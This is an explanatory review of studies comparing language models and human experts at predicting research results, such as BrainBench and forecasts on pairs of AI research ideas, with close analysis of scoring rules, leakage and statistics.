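# Language models and human experts as predictors of research results, and what human forecasts show about understanding

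## Predicting results before an experiment is run

Outcome prediction means predicting the result of an experiment from a description of its method. Researchers do this informally whenever they choose which experiments to run. Since 2024, several groups have tested human experts and language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on the same prediction questions.

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) give a typical question in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. The forecaster reads summaries of two jailbreaking methods, which are techniques for getting a chatbot to produce what its safety training should make it refuse. Three benchmarks (standard sets of test cases) measure how often each attack succeeds, and the forecaster predicts which method did better on more of them. The answer is known because both methods have already been tested. A forecaster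 who could give it in advance could save researchers the work of testing the weaker method.

One dispute is whether language models predict research results better than experts in the field. They did on BrainBench, a test that uses neuroscience abstracts, and a specially trained system did on pairs of AI research ideas, but results on other tests are less favorable to the models. Another dispute is whether forecasts can test a person's understanding. A supervisor, meaning a person responsible for research or systems that an AI largely designs or builds, ought to understand that work, and one possible test is to score the supervisor's forecasts about it. If the AI forecasts better than the supervisor, it is no longer obvious what the supervisor's score measures. No study so far seems to have settled this.

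### How a language model can forecast

Learning to continue text can teach a language model to forecast experiments. During training, the model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in many passages, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal weights to make the correct token more probable. Scientific abstracts usually put the method before the result, so a model that predicts the end of an abstract well from its beginning must have learned, in some form, which results tend to follow which methods.

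Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024), who introduced BrainBench in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, liken this to the intuition that scientists build up over years of reading papers and attending conferences, except that a model can take in far more of the literature. They also argue that blending sources, a well-known fault of language models, is useful for prediction. It produces errors, called hallucinations, when a model has to recall a fact or give an exact citation, but predicting a result that nobody has seen yet is roughly a matter of blending many noisy findings.

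The simplest way to get a forecast out of a model is to ask for one in words and read the reply. Luo and colleagues used a method that needs no reply. They took a published abstract, paired it with a version in which the result was different, and computed the model's perplexity for each. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model; lower means less surprising. For a text of N tokens the formula is

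PPL = exp( −(1/N) · Σ log p(token i | all earlier tokens) ),

which is the inverse of the average probability (the geometric mean, to be exact) that the model gave to each token as it came. The version with the lower perplexity counts as the model's answer, and the size of the gap counts as its confidence. An illustration in *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024), a later study that used the same test, has perplexities of 1.459 for version A and 2.173 for version B. The model thus gave the tokens of A an average probability of about 0.69, against 0.46 for B. Its answer is A, with a gap of 0.714. That gap is not a probability of being right. It can only put the model's answers in order, from the shakiest to the firmest.

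Researchers can also improve a model's forecasts by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on examples of one task. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 6,000 older pairs of research ideas, each labeled with the winner.

### Training cutoffs and leakage

A prediction is a forecast only if the forecaster has not already seen the result. Test-makers therefore look for experiments whose results came out after a model's training cutoff, the date after which no text entered its training. Wen and colleagues built their system on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which has a cutoff of June 1, 2024, and required at least one idea in each test pair to come from after that date. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026), a set of 405 questions from physics, chemistry and biology, drew only on papers from after March 31, 2025.

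Leakage occurs when the answer reaches the forecaster before the forecast, and a late publication date prevents only some of it. Results may circulate as a preprint months before the journal version. The description of the experiment can also reveal the result, since whoever writes it has usually read the whole paper. Wen and colleagues had a language model write their summaries and instructed it to leave out all empirical results. A model with a search tool can look up the answer, so the same team let theirs retrieve only papers from before June 2024. Leakage can affect human forecasters too. Wen and colleagues excluded three of their 225 expert answers because the expert had already read about both ideas, and Sehwag and colleagues recruited their human forecasters separately from the experts who wrote the questions.

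Even modest leakage can noticeably raise a model's score. A model that has the answers to a fifth of a set of two-choice questions and guesses the rest will score 60% on average. Choosing questions that postdate a model's training also becomes less effective as newer models appear. A question from April 2025 is safe for a model whose training ended in March 2025 but may be useless for testing one whose training ended a year later.

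Some teams therefore look for signs of memorisation directly. Luo and colleagues compared each passage's perplexity with how far zlib, an ordinary compression program, could shrink it. Low perplexity in a passage that compresses badly suggests memorisation, because nothing in the wording makes it easy to predict. The Gettysburg Address, which must occur many times in any large collection of English text, showed this pattern, and the BrainBench items did not. However, for a few models Luo and colleagues knew exactly which texts had been used in training, and the ratios for texts inside and outside the training data overlapped heavily. They suspect that models store scientific articles as general patterns, but the overlap also means that the check can miss a paper that appeared in the training data only once. Their comparison by date is probably stronger evidence against memorisation. The models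 did no better on items from early 2023 than on later ones, although an early item was more likely to have had a preprint in the training data.

### Question forms and chance scores

A score means little until one knows what blind guessing would earn, and that depends on the form of the question.

| Form of question | What the forecaster gives | Score from blind guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Choice between two | One of two outcomes | 50% |
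| Multiple choice, one right answer | One of k options | 1/k, so 25% with four options |
| Free answer | A description in the forecaster's own words | Near zero, with no exact figure |
| Number | A value that must fall within an accepted range | The accepted range as a share of the plausible values |

BrainBench and the pairs of research ideas involve choices between two options. *SciPredict* mixes the other three forms, so its overall chance score is hard to calculate. Its graders mark free answers against one to ten criteria that experts wrote for each question, so the score for a vague answer depends on how strict those criteria are. If a numerical effect could plausibly lie anywhere between 0 and 50 and the scorer accepts anything from 20 to 25, a random guess succeeds one time in ten. Multiple-choice questions can also have several correct options. Four options allow 15 non-empty combinations,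 so a random guess at the exact combination is right about 7% of the time. A score of 25% on a test of this kind may therefore be well above chance, even though it is lower than the 50% expected from guessing on a two-way test.

Even for questions of the same form, the scoring rule can change the chance score. Wen and colleagues showed the models each pair of ideas twice, with the order reversed the second time, and counted an answer as right only if it was correct both times. Under this rule, a model that guesses at random each time scores 25%, and one that always picks the first idea scores zero. A model that picks the same idea both times for an irrelevant reason can still score 50%. The human experts answered each pair once, so their chance score was always 50%.

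Some tests inside automated research loops require a ranking. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026), language models rank many candidate changes to an AI system by predicted benefit. The score is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual orders, which is 1 for a perfect match and averages 0 for random guessing.

### Accuracy, calibration and the human baseline

In a hypothetical example, a researcher and a language model answer the same 100 questions, each with two possible answers, and give a confidence for every answer. The researcher's accuracy is 60% and the model's is 65%. The model gives 90% confidence every time. The researcher gives 55% on 80 of the questions and is right on 44 of them. She gives 80% on the other 20 and is right on 16.

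Calibration is the match between a forecaster's stated confidence and how often the forecasts are right. The researcher is perfectly calibrated, since 44 of the 80 forecasts made with 55% confidence were right, as were 16 of the 20 made with 80% confidence. The model's confidence is 25 points too high. For a laboratory that can act on only 20 forecasts, the researcher's are more useful, even though the model is more accurate overall. If the laboratory takes the researcher's 20 most confident forecasts, 16 are right. If it takes 20 of the model's, it can expect 13 to be right, because the model's confidence can't be used to pick out the better ones. Lowering the model's confidence to 65% on every forecast would make its calibration perfect, but the laboratory still couldn't tell which forecasts to choose.

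Published studies often use "calibrated" in a looser sense, to mean that accuracy rises with confidence. A forecaster can meet this standard and still be far too confident in every prediction. Luo and colleagues use the word this way because their measure of confidence, a gap in perplexity, can rank answers but doesn't give a percentage to check against the results. Sehwag and colleagues likewise examine whether accuracy rises as a forecaster rates an outcome more predictable.

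The researcher's 60% is the human baseline here, meaning the human score, under stated conditions, that the model is compared with. Changing those conditions can change whether the model or the humans score higher. If five researchers vote on each question, and each is right 60% of the time and makes mistakes independently of the others, the majority will be right about 68% of the time. The model's 65% is better than the single researcher's score but worse than the panel's. A real panel would gain less from voting, because experts have read the same papers and tend to make the same mistakes. With only 100 questions, a gap of five points could also easily be luck.

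Wen and colleagues took the majority vote of five researchers as their main baseline. They also reported the score of the best researcher on each topic, but they chose that researcher by results on the same questions, which inflates the human score. Sehwag and colleagues had their experts answer once without background information and once with it. Time also matters, and is perhaps the most important condition when the comparison is with supervisors. The experts in the study by Wen and colleagues spent about nine minutes on each answer, and the work was not their own. A supervisor may have worked on a project for months, so these answers are weak evidence of how well a supervisor would predict its results.

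### Forecasts and situation awareness

The idea of testing supervisors by their forecasts has a precedent in research on how people operate aircraft and other complex machinery. The most widely used account of an operator's situation awareness, by Mica Endsley, has three levels. IEEE's *Situational Awareness* sets them out with examples. Perception is noticing the state of the things that matter, as when a pilot reads the altitude and heading. Comprehension is combining those observations into a coherent picture of what is going on. Projection, which follows the other two, is anticipating what the system will do next.

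For a person supervising the training of a new model that an AI designed, perception would be seeing that the error has begun to swing up and down. Comprehension would be recognising that the training procedure is changing the weights in steps that are too large, and projection would be expecting the run to fail within the hour unless someone makes the steps smaller. A forecast belongs to this third level because it concerns a state that does not exist yet. Forecasts of experiments do not fit the level exactly, because the IEEE account describes projection as predicting how things will develop if nobody acts, and an experiment is an action. A forecast of its result is therefore a conditional projection of what will happen if someone makes a particular change. In Endsley's model each level depends on those below it, so a good forecast looks like evidence of comprehension.

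Predicting results is a current concern because AI systems now do a good part of AI research. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the AI company Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its Claude models "lead" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. On the company's scale, a model leads a task when it completes most of it from a high-level instruction while a human supervises. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work. METR, an independent research organisation, followed in November with its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

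The claim that models already predict better than experts began in neuroscience, with BrainBench. In AI research, the claim became more limited, that models can learn to predict better if given enough past results. Studies in 2026 then measured how well newer models predict the results of machine learning experiments. An opposing view is that the models' lead is uneven and their confidence unreliable. Some researchers treat supervisors' forecasts as a usable test of understanding, while others hold that good forecasting and understanding can each occur without the other. Neither position settles how to score a supervisor when the AI predicts better. One option is to count only the information that the person's forecast adds to the AI's.

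## The case from neuroscience that models predict better than experts

BrainBench is the main evidence that language models can predict research results better than experts in the field. Luo and colleagues published the study in *Nature Human Behaviour* in November 2024. Fifteen models picked the real outcome of a neuroscience experiment from two candidates 81.4% of the time on average, while neuroscientists did so 63.4% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. All fifteen models came out in 2022 or 2023, so the scores don't measure what current models can do.

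### How the test works

The items come from abstracts that the *Journal of Neuroscience* published in 2023. For each item, a neuroscientist on the team took a real abstract and wrote a second version with a different result. The changes were small, such as saying that activity "decreases" where it had increased, or exchanging the roles of two brain regions. The background and method stayed the same. The test-taker sees both versions and has to pick the real one. The items cover the journal's five sections: behavioural and cognitive neuroscience (which is overrepresented), systems and circuits, the neurobiology of disease, development and repair, and cellular and molecular neuroscience.

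Writing a good false version of an abstract is hard. If one sentence now describes an increase in activity and the next still refers to "this decrease", a reader can spot the change without knowing any neuroscience. The instructions therefore require writers to change every phrase that depends on the altered result. They also warn against false results that might be true. For example, the abstract of a brain-imaging study of learning may mention the hippocampus and leave out the striatum, another brain region, although both were active. Replacing "hippocampus" with "striatum" would then not make the abstract wrong. The team's neuroscientists wrote 200 items under these rules. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, wrote another 100, which the team scored separately.

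The team recruited 202 neuroscientists through social media and an email newsletter and kept 171. It excluded the other 31 because they failed simple control questions, never gave a confidence or expertise rating, or admitted to cheating. The remaining participants had ten years of experience on average, and most were doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers or academic staff. Each answered nine items, six of them from the human-made set, and rated their confidence and expertise for each. The team then removed answers about abstracts that the participant recognised and answers that took less than five seconds. This left 1,011 answers to the 200 human-made items, or about five per item.

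The models answered by perplexity: the version with the lower perplexity counted as the choice. A little algebra shows what this rule compares. Let M be everything in the abstract before the first changed word, R the rest of the real version, and R′ the rest of the altered one. If both versions have N tokens, then

ln( PPL(altered) / PPL(real) ) = (1/N) · [ ln p(R | M) − ln p(R′ | M) ].

Both versions share the opening M, so its probability cancels. The score then measures how much more probable the real ending is than the false one under the model, given the background and method, and in this sense it is a forecast.

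The perplexities of 1.459 and 2.173 in the illustration can only be schematic. The natural logarithm of their ratio is about 0.40, which in an abstract of 250 tokens would make the real version some 10^43 times as probable as the altered one. Changing a few words should have a far smaller effect. If the model gives the real ending 20 times the probability of the false one, and the real abstract has a perplexity of 8.00, an altered version of the same length has a perplexity of about 8.10.

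To test whether accuracy rose with confidence, Luo and colleagues sorted the 200 items by the size of this gap, divided them into 20 groups of ten, and compared the groups' accuracy. The gap is a rough measure of confidence because it depends partly on how dense or unusual the prose is, as well as on how strongly the model favours one result. If the real abstract had a perplexity of 16 instead of 8, the same odds of 20 to 1 would give a gap of 0.19.

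### What the scores were

All fifteen models beat the human average in all five subfields. Models with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable weights inside a model) did about as well as models many times larger. The models below that size that Luo and colleagues tested generally scored lower.

| Forecaster | BrainBench accuracy |
|---|---|
| Neuroscientists, all answers | 63.4% |
| Neuroscientists, the fifth of answers with the highest self-rated expertise | 66.2% |
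| GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, trained only on neuroscience | 63% |
| GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, trained only on neuroscience | 72% |
| TinyLlama, 1.1 billion parameters | 70.5% (chat version 65.5%) |
| Phi-3, 3.8 billion parameters | 82.5% |
| Average of the fifteen main models, about 7 to 180 billion parameters | 81.4% |

Phi-3, which Microsoft released in April 2024, is the exception among the small models. Luo and colleagues attribute its score to well-chosen training data.

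Six of the fifteen models were chat versions, which had received extra training to hold conversations. They scored two to four points lower than their base versions. Luo and colleagues suspect that this training impairs scientific inference, but it may only make BrainBench a less accurate measure of it. BrainBench takes its answers from the probabilities that a model gives to ordinary prose, and chat training changes those probabilities.

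The published confidence interval puts the models' lead at 17 to 20 points. It treats each model as a separate observation, but all fifteen answered the same 200 questions, and their item difficulties show that the same questions tended to be hard across models. A new set of 200 abstracts could therefore shift the result by more than this interval suggests. A rough calculation from the number of items and human answers gives a margin of about six points either way, which is wider than the published interval but much smaller than the 18-point lead.

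The human baseline is more open to doubt than the models' average. Neuroscience is a broad field, and participants received abstracts chosen at random from across it. When Luo and colleagues counted only the fifth of answers with the highest self-rated expertise, accuracy rose to just 66.2%. Even that top fifth included self-ratings as low as about 50 out of 100, so few answers came from people who considered themselves specialists in the topic. The experts' 63.4% average is also for people answering alone. A majority vote of five such experts would be right about 74% of the time if their mistakes were independent, and a real panel would probably score lower. On these figures the models would also beat a panel of general neuroscientists, but the study did not test neuroscientists on experiments from their own laboratories.

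The experts and all fifteen models were right more often when they were more confident, so they were calibrated in a loose sense. Researchers computed each model's confidence from its probabilities, as the gap in perplexity. On *SciPredict*, a later test, models had to state their confidence in words, and they were not right more often when they said they were more confident.

Perplexity scoring also limits who can repeat the study, because it requires the probability of every token in a given text. Researchers can compute these probabilities when they have a model's weights but usually can't get them from a commercial chatbot. Later work by members of the same group, up to the end of 2025, still used GPT-2 and the Llama 2 models from 2023. Phi-3 did about as well as models up to 50 times its size, which might mean that scores on this test level off a little above 80%. Some of the remaining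 items may be impossible to predict from the abstract.

### BrainGPT and the explanation from patterns

Luo and colleagues then tried to improve Mistral-7B, a freely available model, by fine-tuning it on neuroscience publications from 2002 to 2022. The training data contained 1.3 billion tokens from 332,807 abstracts and 123,085 full articles in 100 journals. They used low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a smaller set of added weights, in this case about 8% as many. They called the resulting model BrainGPT.

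BrainGPT scored 3% higher on BrainBench than the model it came from. On 200 items that is about six more correct answers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Luo and colleagues report a highly significant statistical test, but it compares the perplexity of the correct abstracts before and after fine-tuning. It shows that the training changed how the model handles neuroscience prose, as expected after 1.3 billion tokens of it. The false abstracts are also neuroscience prose, so the training presumably lowered their perplexity too. The forecasts would improve only if the training changed the difference in perplexity between the correct and false versions of an abstract.

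They think the models do better because neuroscience results follow patterns spread thinly across thousands of noisy papers, more than any person can absorb. In their view, blending information from many papers counts as hallucination in a backward-looking test, which measures recall, but as generalisation in a forward-looking test such as BrainBench, which measures prediction.

BrainBench supports this view only indirectly. The models chose between two results that a neuroscientist had already written down, one of which was right, so they had no opportunity to invent a wrong one themselves. Luo and colleagues regard this two-way choice as a first step towards systems that generate several possible results and judge how likely each one is. They suspect that predicting neuroscience results is a matter of blending noisy signals rather than deduction. To test this, they suggest letting a model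 reason step by step, which should improve its score only if the task depends on deduction. They left that experiment for later.

Luo, Sun and Love (2024), in *Matching domain experts by training from scratch on domain knowledge*, tested whether statistical patterns in the neuroscience literature were enough to produce expert-level scores without the general abilities that come from broader training. They trained the smallest version of GPT-2, a much weaker design from 2019, only on the same 1.3 billion tokens. It scored 63%, level with the experts. To reach that score, they had to build a new tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens, from neuroscience papers. The general-purpose tokenizer tended to break the names of brain regions and chemicals into fragments, and the model trained with it scored lower. Fine-tuning the ordinary GPT-2 on the neuroscience papers worked about as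 well, at 63.5%.

A model this small has little ability to reason in any ordinary sense, so the result fits the explanation that models predict from patterns. But the test may contain clues that a simple statistical model can pick up and people overlook, which could also explain the result.

### Whether picking the real abstract is forecasting

Wen and colleagues, who built the test on pairs of AI research ideas, make a version of this objection. They call BrainBench easy because even a fine-tuned model with 7 billion parameters scores above 80%, but the experts' 63.4% shows that it isn't easy for people. Their more serious point is that in BrainBench, somebody who knows the answer has edited one text to make another, and the test-taker looks for the edit. Their own test uses two descriptions written separately, neither of which contains a result.

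Editing could give the answer away in several ways. The false sentence might read oddly or describe a kind of result that neuroscientists rarely report. The writer might have missed a phrase later in the abstract that fits only the real result. GPT-4's instructions list faults from its earlier attempts, including edits that contradicted the conclusion or clashed with other sentences. Human writers presumably made such mistakes less often, and the team checked every item, but a single leftover phrase is enough to give a model an advantage. The original background may also hint at the result, since the researchers wrote it after they knew what they had found.

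To see where the models' accuracy came from, Luo and colleagues first gave them only the individual sentences that contained a change, in the real and the altered form, without the rest of the abstract. Accuracy fell steeply. Odd wording or an unusual type of result is therefore unlikely to explain most of the score, because both would still be visible in the sentence alone. But the missing context included the background, any other results and the conclusion as well as the method, so the check shows that the models use the rest of the abstract but not which part.

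They next made the context irrelevant by swapping sentences between abstracts from the same subfield. Accuracy was lower than with the original abstract but higher than with no context. Some of the benefit of context therefore comes from general neuroscience text, which may only prepare the model for the vocabulary and style. The rest depends on the particular study, but this test doesn't show how much of it comes from matching the result to the method, as forecasting requires, and how much from checking that two statements of the result agree.

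An analysis in the supplement bears more directly on this. Luo and colleagues tracked the difference in perplexity through each abstract, token by token. At the first changed word, the model has processed only the preceding text, which is mostly background and method, so a correct choice there is close to a real forecast. In more than half of the abstracts, the correct version had the lower perplexity both at that point and at the end. Luo and colleagues report that the model started out wrong and ended up right in 20% of abstracts. In those cases, something after the first changed word decided the answer, possibly a second result that the method made predictable or just a better fit with the conclusion.

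One token is a crude basis for a forecast, since "increases" may have a higher probability than "decreases" just because it is the more common word. The analysis still suggests that the 81.4% mixes the ability to predict a result from a method with the ability to recognise which result fits the text that follows. A cleaner test would cut each abstract off before the first result and compare the probabilities of short statements of the two outcomes. Human participants could answer the same shortened question. In BrainBench they also saw the whole abstract and could have used the same clues, but people are probably worse than models at noticing small statistical irregularities in a text.

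The models' success with reversed text at first seems to support the objection. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* trained three sizes of GPT-2 on neuroscience papers with all their characters in reverse order, then tested them on BrainBench reversed in the same way. They did slightly better than models trained on normal text, though the difference was well within chance. A reversed abstract begins with its conclusion, so the model reaches the altered result before it has processed any of the method, and it's hard to see how it could be predicting the result from the method.

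The rules of probability resolve the puzzle. The probability of a method and a result together can be split in two ways:

p(M) · p(R | M) = p(R) · p(M | R).

A forward model predicts each token from the text to its left, and a reversed model from the text to its right. The reversed model can't predict the result from the method, but it can assign the method a lower probability after a false result than after a true one. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens should give the same number in both directions. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models*, prove this for any fixed order of the tokens, provided that the model has learned the true probabilities. Success with reversed text would therefore be expected if the models had learned either how methods and results go together or how to spot an inconsistent abstract. The experiment can't distinguish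 between the two. It was originally designed to show that success on language tasks does not make these models good models of human language processing.

The proof also exposed faults in the original experiment. The researchers had omitted the marker that opens each text and had built a separate tokenizer for the reversed papers, so the forward and reversed models were not assigning probabilities to the same sequence of tokens. These faults undermine comparisons of perplexity between forward and reversed models. They should matter less for accuracy, because each model compares two abstracts split by the same tokenizer. Luo, Xu and colleagues corrected the faults and trained 27 new models. The perplexities of the forward and reversed models now correlated above 0.99, with those of the forward models slightly lower, and performance on BrainBench was again broadly similar.

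Memorisation could also undermine the results, but the compression test and the comparison by publication date showed no sign of it. Training data for the Llama 2 models ended in September 2022 and for Galactica, a family of models built for science, in July 2022, so only an early preprint could have leaked. The strongest check is the GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters, which Luo and colleagues trained only on published papers up to 2022, without preprints. It scored 72%, nearly nine points above the experts, or about two and a half standard errors, and memorisation of the answers can't explain any of that lead. The larger models scored another nine points higher on average, and this check can't rule out memorisation there. Their size is the most likely reason for the difference, but a few leaked preprints could have contributed.

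### Which items people and models find hard

Luo and colleagues also asked whether the same items were difficult for models and for people. For people, they measured an item's difficulty by the share of experts who got it right. For a model, they used the perplexity of the false version minus that of the real one, which is large when the item is easy and negative when the model is wrong. They then ranked the items by difficulty and correlated the rankings. The correlation averaged 0.75 between pairs of models and 0.15 between a model and the experts, where 0 would mean no relation.

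The contrast is partly an effect of measurement. Each item had only about five human answers, so its human difficulty score is very noisy. Suppose the true share of experts who would get an item right varies between items with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Chance would add about as much variation, and two separate groups of five experts would agree on difficulty with a correlation of only about 0.5. The 0.15 correlation between models and experts would then correspond to a true correlation of roughly 0.2. The models' scores have no such sampling noise. They also share influences unrelated to neuroscience, because the length and density of an abstract affect the perplexity gap in every model.

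Even after this allowance, the agreement between models and experts is low. Luo and colleagues report similar results for the 100 items that GPT-4 wrote, with correlations of 0.27 between models and experts and 0.83 between models. The models trained on reversed text agreed with the experts even less than forward models of the same sizes did (0.05 versus 0.13).

The low correlation suggests that models and experts draw on different information, or use it differently. If models only did what experts do with fewer mistakes, they would struggle with the items that experts usually get wrong. An expert will sometimes be right where the models are wrong, so Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, could improve the accuracy of Llama 2 chat models on the GPT-4 items by adding a human's answers. The high correlation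 between models makes one model less useful as a check on another, because when one is confidently wrong about an experiment, the others will often be wrong about it too.

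## The case from AI research that models can learn to predict better than experts

In AI research, language models needed special training before they beat experts. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on past comparisons between research ideas, and it then picked the better of two newer ideas in 77% of 1,585 pairs. Experts also judged 45 of these pairs. The fine-tuned model was right on 64.4% of them, and the experts' majority vote was right on 48.9%. The 77% figure is solid, but the lead over the experts could be luck because it comes from only 45 pairs.

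### Where the pairs came from

The pairs come from papers at ten conferences in language processing, machine learning, computer vision and robotics. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet read the result tables, listed the competing methods with their scores, and wrote a summary of each method. Papers tend to describe their own method at length and the older methods they compare it with in a line or two, so a forecaster could pick the likely winner by choosing the fuller description. Wen and colleagues therefore found the original paper behind each older method and had Claude summarise that instead. They dropped any method whose original paper they couldn't find.

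The researchers compared methods only within a single paper, because scores from different papers often reflect different settings. The winner was the method that did better on more benchmarks. They excluded ties and pairs with fewer than three benchmarks. They put pairs in which both ideas dated from before June 2024 in the training set and the rest in the test set.

Sixteen students of computer science or electronic engineering then checked the test pairs against the original papers. They earned $5 per check, but a student who made a mistake lost $3 to the student who caught it. The most common error was misjudging whether a high score was good or bad. A high attack success rate, for example, is good in a paper that proposes an attack but bad in one that proposes a defence. Over four rounds of cross-checking, each on 400 random pairs, the share of wrong labels fell from 11% to 2.5%. Errors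 at that final rate would lower even a perfect forecaster's accuracy by only two or three points. The final set has 1,585 pairs, according to both the preprint and the abstract that Wen and colleagues published in 2025 at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

### Retrieval and fine-tuning

The system searches the literature before it predicts. A language model writes a search query based on the research goal and the two ideas. At least one of the ideas is new, so no earlier paper can have compared them directly, and the query instead covers similar ideas or components of the new one. A search engine returns the 15 most relevant preprints from before June 2024. The model summarises each one in relation to the query, discards the irrelevant ones, and either writes another query or stops.

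Retrieving papers improved the model's predictions only when it received more than their abstracts. On 600 test pairs, GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning scored 42.0% with no retrieval, 38.8% with only the abstracts of the papers it found, and 53.0% with summaries of their full text. With abstracts alone, it leaned towards the older idea.

Retrieval brought the untuned model to about 52% on the full test set. Fine-tuning on the 6,000 older pairs, with only the winner as the target, raised this to 77.0%. Wen and colleagues also tried to teach the model to reason first. GPT-4.1 wrote several arguments for each training pair, the team kept those that ended in the right answer, and the model trained on one of them. It scored 48.0% when that argument was picked at random and 47.8% when a language model picked it. Wen and colleagues suspect that the arguments were bad. A model that is close to guessing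 will often reach the right answer for a wrong reason, and a filter that checks only the answer keeps those arguments. They list as a limitation that the fine-tuned model that predicts only the winner gives no argument that a researcher could check.

### What the scoring rule hides

Wen and colleagues conclude that models without fine-tuning, including OpenAI's reasoning model o3, do no better than random guessing, but their scoring rule doesn't support this. The rule counts an answer only if it is right in both orders, so independent coin flips would score 25%. A score of 52% is about twice that, and would be consistent with guessing only if the model almost always gave the same answer in both orders.

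Let s be the score under this rule and c the share of pairs on which the model picks the same idea in both orders. On the remaining pairs it is right exactly once out of twice, so its ordinary accuracy, averaged over the two orders, is

accuracy = s + (1 − c)/2.

For untuned GPT-4.1, s is about 0.52. Its ordinary accuracy was 52%, close to guessing, if it never switched, and 76% if all its failures came from switching. Wen and colleagues don't report c, so the actual figure could be anywhere between the two.

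*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026), a follow-up study, used the same scoring rule on other models and a different set of idea pairs. It also reported the figure missing from the earlier study, how often each model was consistent. The last column of the table shows the values obtained by applying the formula above to its results.

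| Model | Score under the two-order rule | Same pick in both orders | Right when the pick stayed the same | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untuned | 20.1% | 29% | 69% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1-8B, untuned | 30.0% | 52% | 58% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, untuned | 40.7% | 59% | 68% | 61% |
| GPT-5, untuned, high reasoning effort | 61.1% | 89% | 69% | 67% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on winners | 77.1% | 94% | 82% | 80% |

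The untuned Qwen3-8B, a freely available model with 8 billion parameters, scored 20%, mainly because it chose by position. On the pairs where it didn't switch its answer when the order changed, it was right about as often as GPT-5. On the test set that Wen and colleagues built, it scored 2.7%, which means that nearly all its answers depended on the order.

If GPT-4.1 had been as consistent as GPT-5, its 52% would correspond to an ordinary accuracy of about 57%, which on a test of this size would indicate modest but real knowledge. It also follows that fine-tuning both teaches the model something about which ideas win and stops it from answering by position. Qwen3-8B gained 57 points under the two-order rule but only 24 in ordinary accuracy. Some of GPT-4.1's 25-point gain probably also comes from no longer answering by position. This doesn't weaken the 77% result, because ordinary accuracy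 can't be lower than the score under the two-order rule.

### The comparison with 25 experts

Wen and colleagues recruited 25 human experts in language processing, five for each of five topics (long texts, alignment, reasoning, agents and efficient models), and drew 6 to 12 test pairs per topic. Of the experts, 68% had published on their assigned topic. They had written 18.6 papers on average, with a range of 2 to 90. They spent 9.1 minutes on each pair, gave a reason for every choice, and received $50 for the set. They judged nine pairs each on average, so they earned about $37 an hour. Wen and colleagues mention no bonus for accuracy and don't say whether the experts could search the literature, as the system did.

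The system was right on 29 of the 45 pairs, and the experts' majority vote was right on 22. If these were two separate samples, a standard test would give a p-value between 0.13 and 0.14, well above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. Two equally good forecasters would differ by at least this much about one time in seven.

Both forecasters judged the same pairs, so the two samples aren't independent. The right test uses only the pairs that one forecaster got right and the other got wrong. The system must have got seven more of these right than the experts did, but the published totals don't show how many such pairs there were.

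| Pairs only the experts got right | Pairs only the system got right | p-value (exact McNemar test) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 0.016 |
| 1 | 8 | 0.039 |
| 2 | 9 | 0.065 |
| 8 | 15 | 0.21 |

The last row shows roughly what to expect if the system's mistakes were unrelated to the experts'. The system's lead is statistically significant only if the experts were right and the system wrong on at most one of the 45 pairs. That would be surprising, since the experts' vote did no better than chance. Wen and colleagues could settle this by publishing the answers for each pair.

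A larger study would be affordable. Researchers would need about 155 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of this size with separate samples. Five experts on each pair would cost around $4,300 in total at the same rate of pay.

With only 45 pairs, the experts' 48.9% is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 35% to 63%. Wen and colleagues also describe these pairs as a challenging subset without explaining what made them challenging, and the system scored 13 points lower on them than on the full test set. The experts' 48.9% should not be compared with the system's 77% on the full test set, because we don't know how the experts would have done on the other pairs.

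Still, these answers show little sign of expert skill. Individual experts agreed with the majority of their group 75.1% of the time, which Wen and colleagues compare to the agreement between reviewers of conference papers. But each expert's own vote counts toward the majority, and five people flipping coins would agree with their majority 69% of the time. If experts agreed with the majority equally often when it was right and when it was wrong, a single expert was right about 49% of the time, and voting can't improve on that. In the study by Luo and colleagues, neuroscientists who took BrainBench alone were right 63.4% of the time.

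Counting only the best researcher on each topic raises the human score to 60.0%, or 27 pairs, two fewer than the system. Wen and colleagues present this as a ceiling for human performance. But each person judged only about nine pairs, so selecting the top scorers afterward inflates the score a great deal. If all 25 researchers had flipped coins independently, the best of the five on each topic would have averaged about 69%. The 60.0% is therefore no evidence that some of the experts could do the task.

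The system was scored more strictly than the experts, because it had to be right with each pair shown in both orders, while they answered each pair only once. If it was as consistent on these pairs as the fine-tuned Qwen3-8B was on its own test, its ordinary accuracy would be about 67%. This makes it somewhat more likely that the system really is better than the experts, but 45 pairs are still too few to establish that.

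### Possible shortcuts

A system trained only on which idea won may learn which kinds of idea tend to win without learning why. Researchers usually publish a new method because it beat older ones, so the newer idea in a pair taken from a published paper probably won, and a system could learn simply to pick it. The summaries leave out dates, but a model trained on the literature up to 2024 can recognise many of the older methods.

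Wen and colleagues tested whether the system relied on novelty by splitting the pairs into those where the newer idea won, those where the older one won, and those where the two appeared within three months of each other. Accuracy was similar in all three groups, whereas a system that relied on novelty would have done badly when the older idea won. They also divided the pairs by whether the winning idea had the longer description, and found a slight bias towards longer descriptions. Attaching the names of ten famous laboratories to the losing ideas had little effect on the system's predictions.

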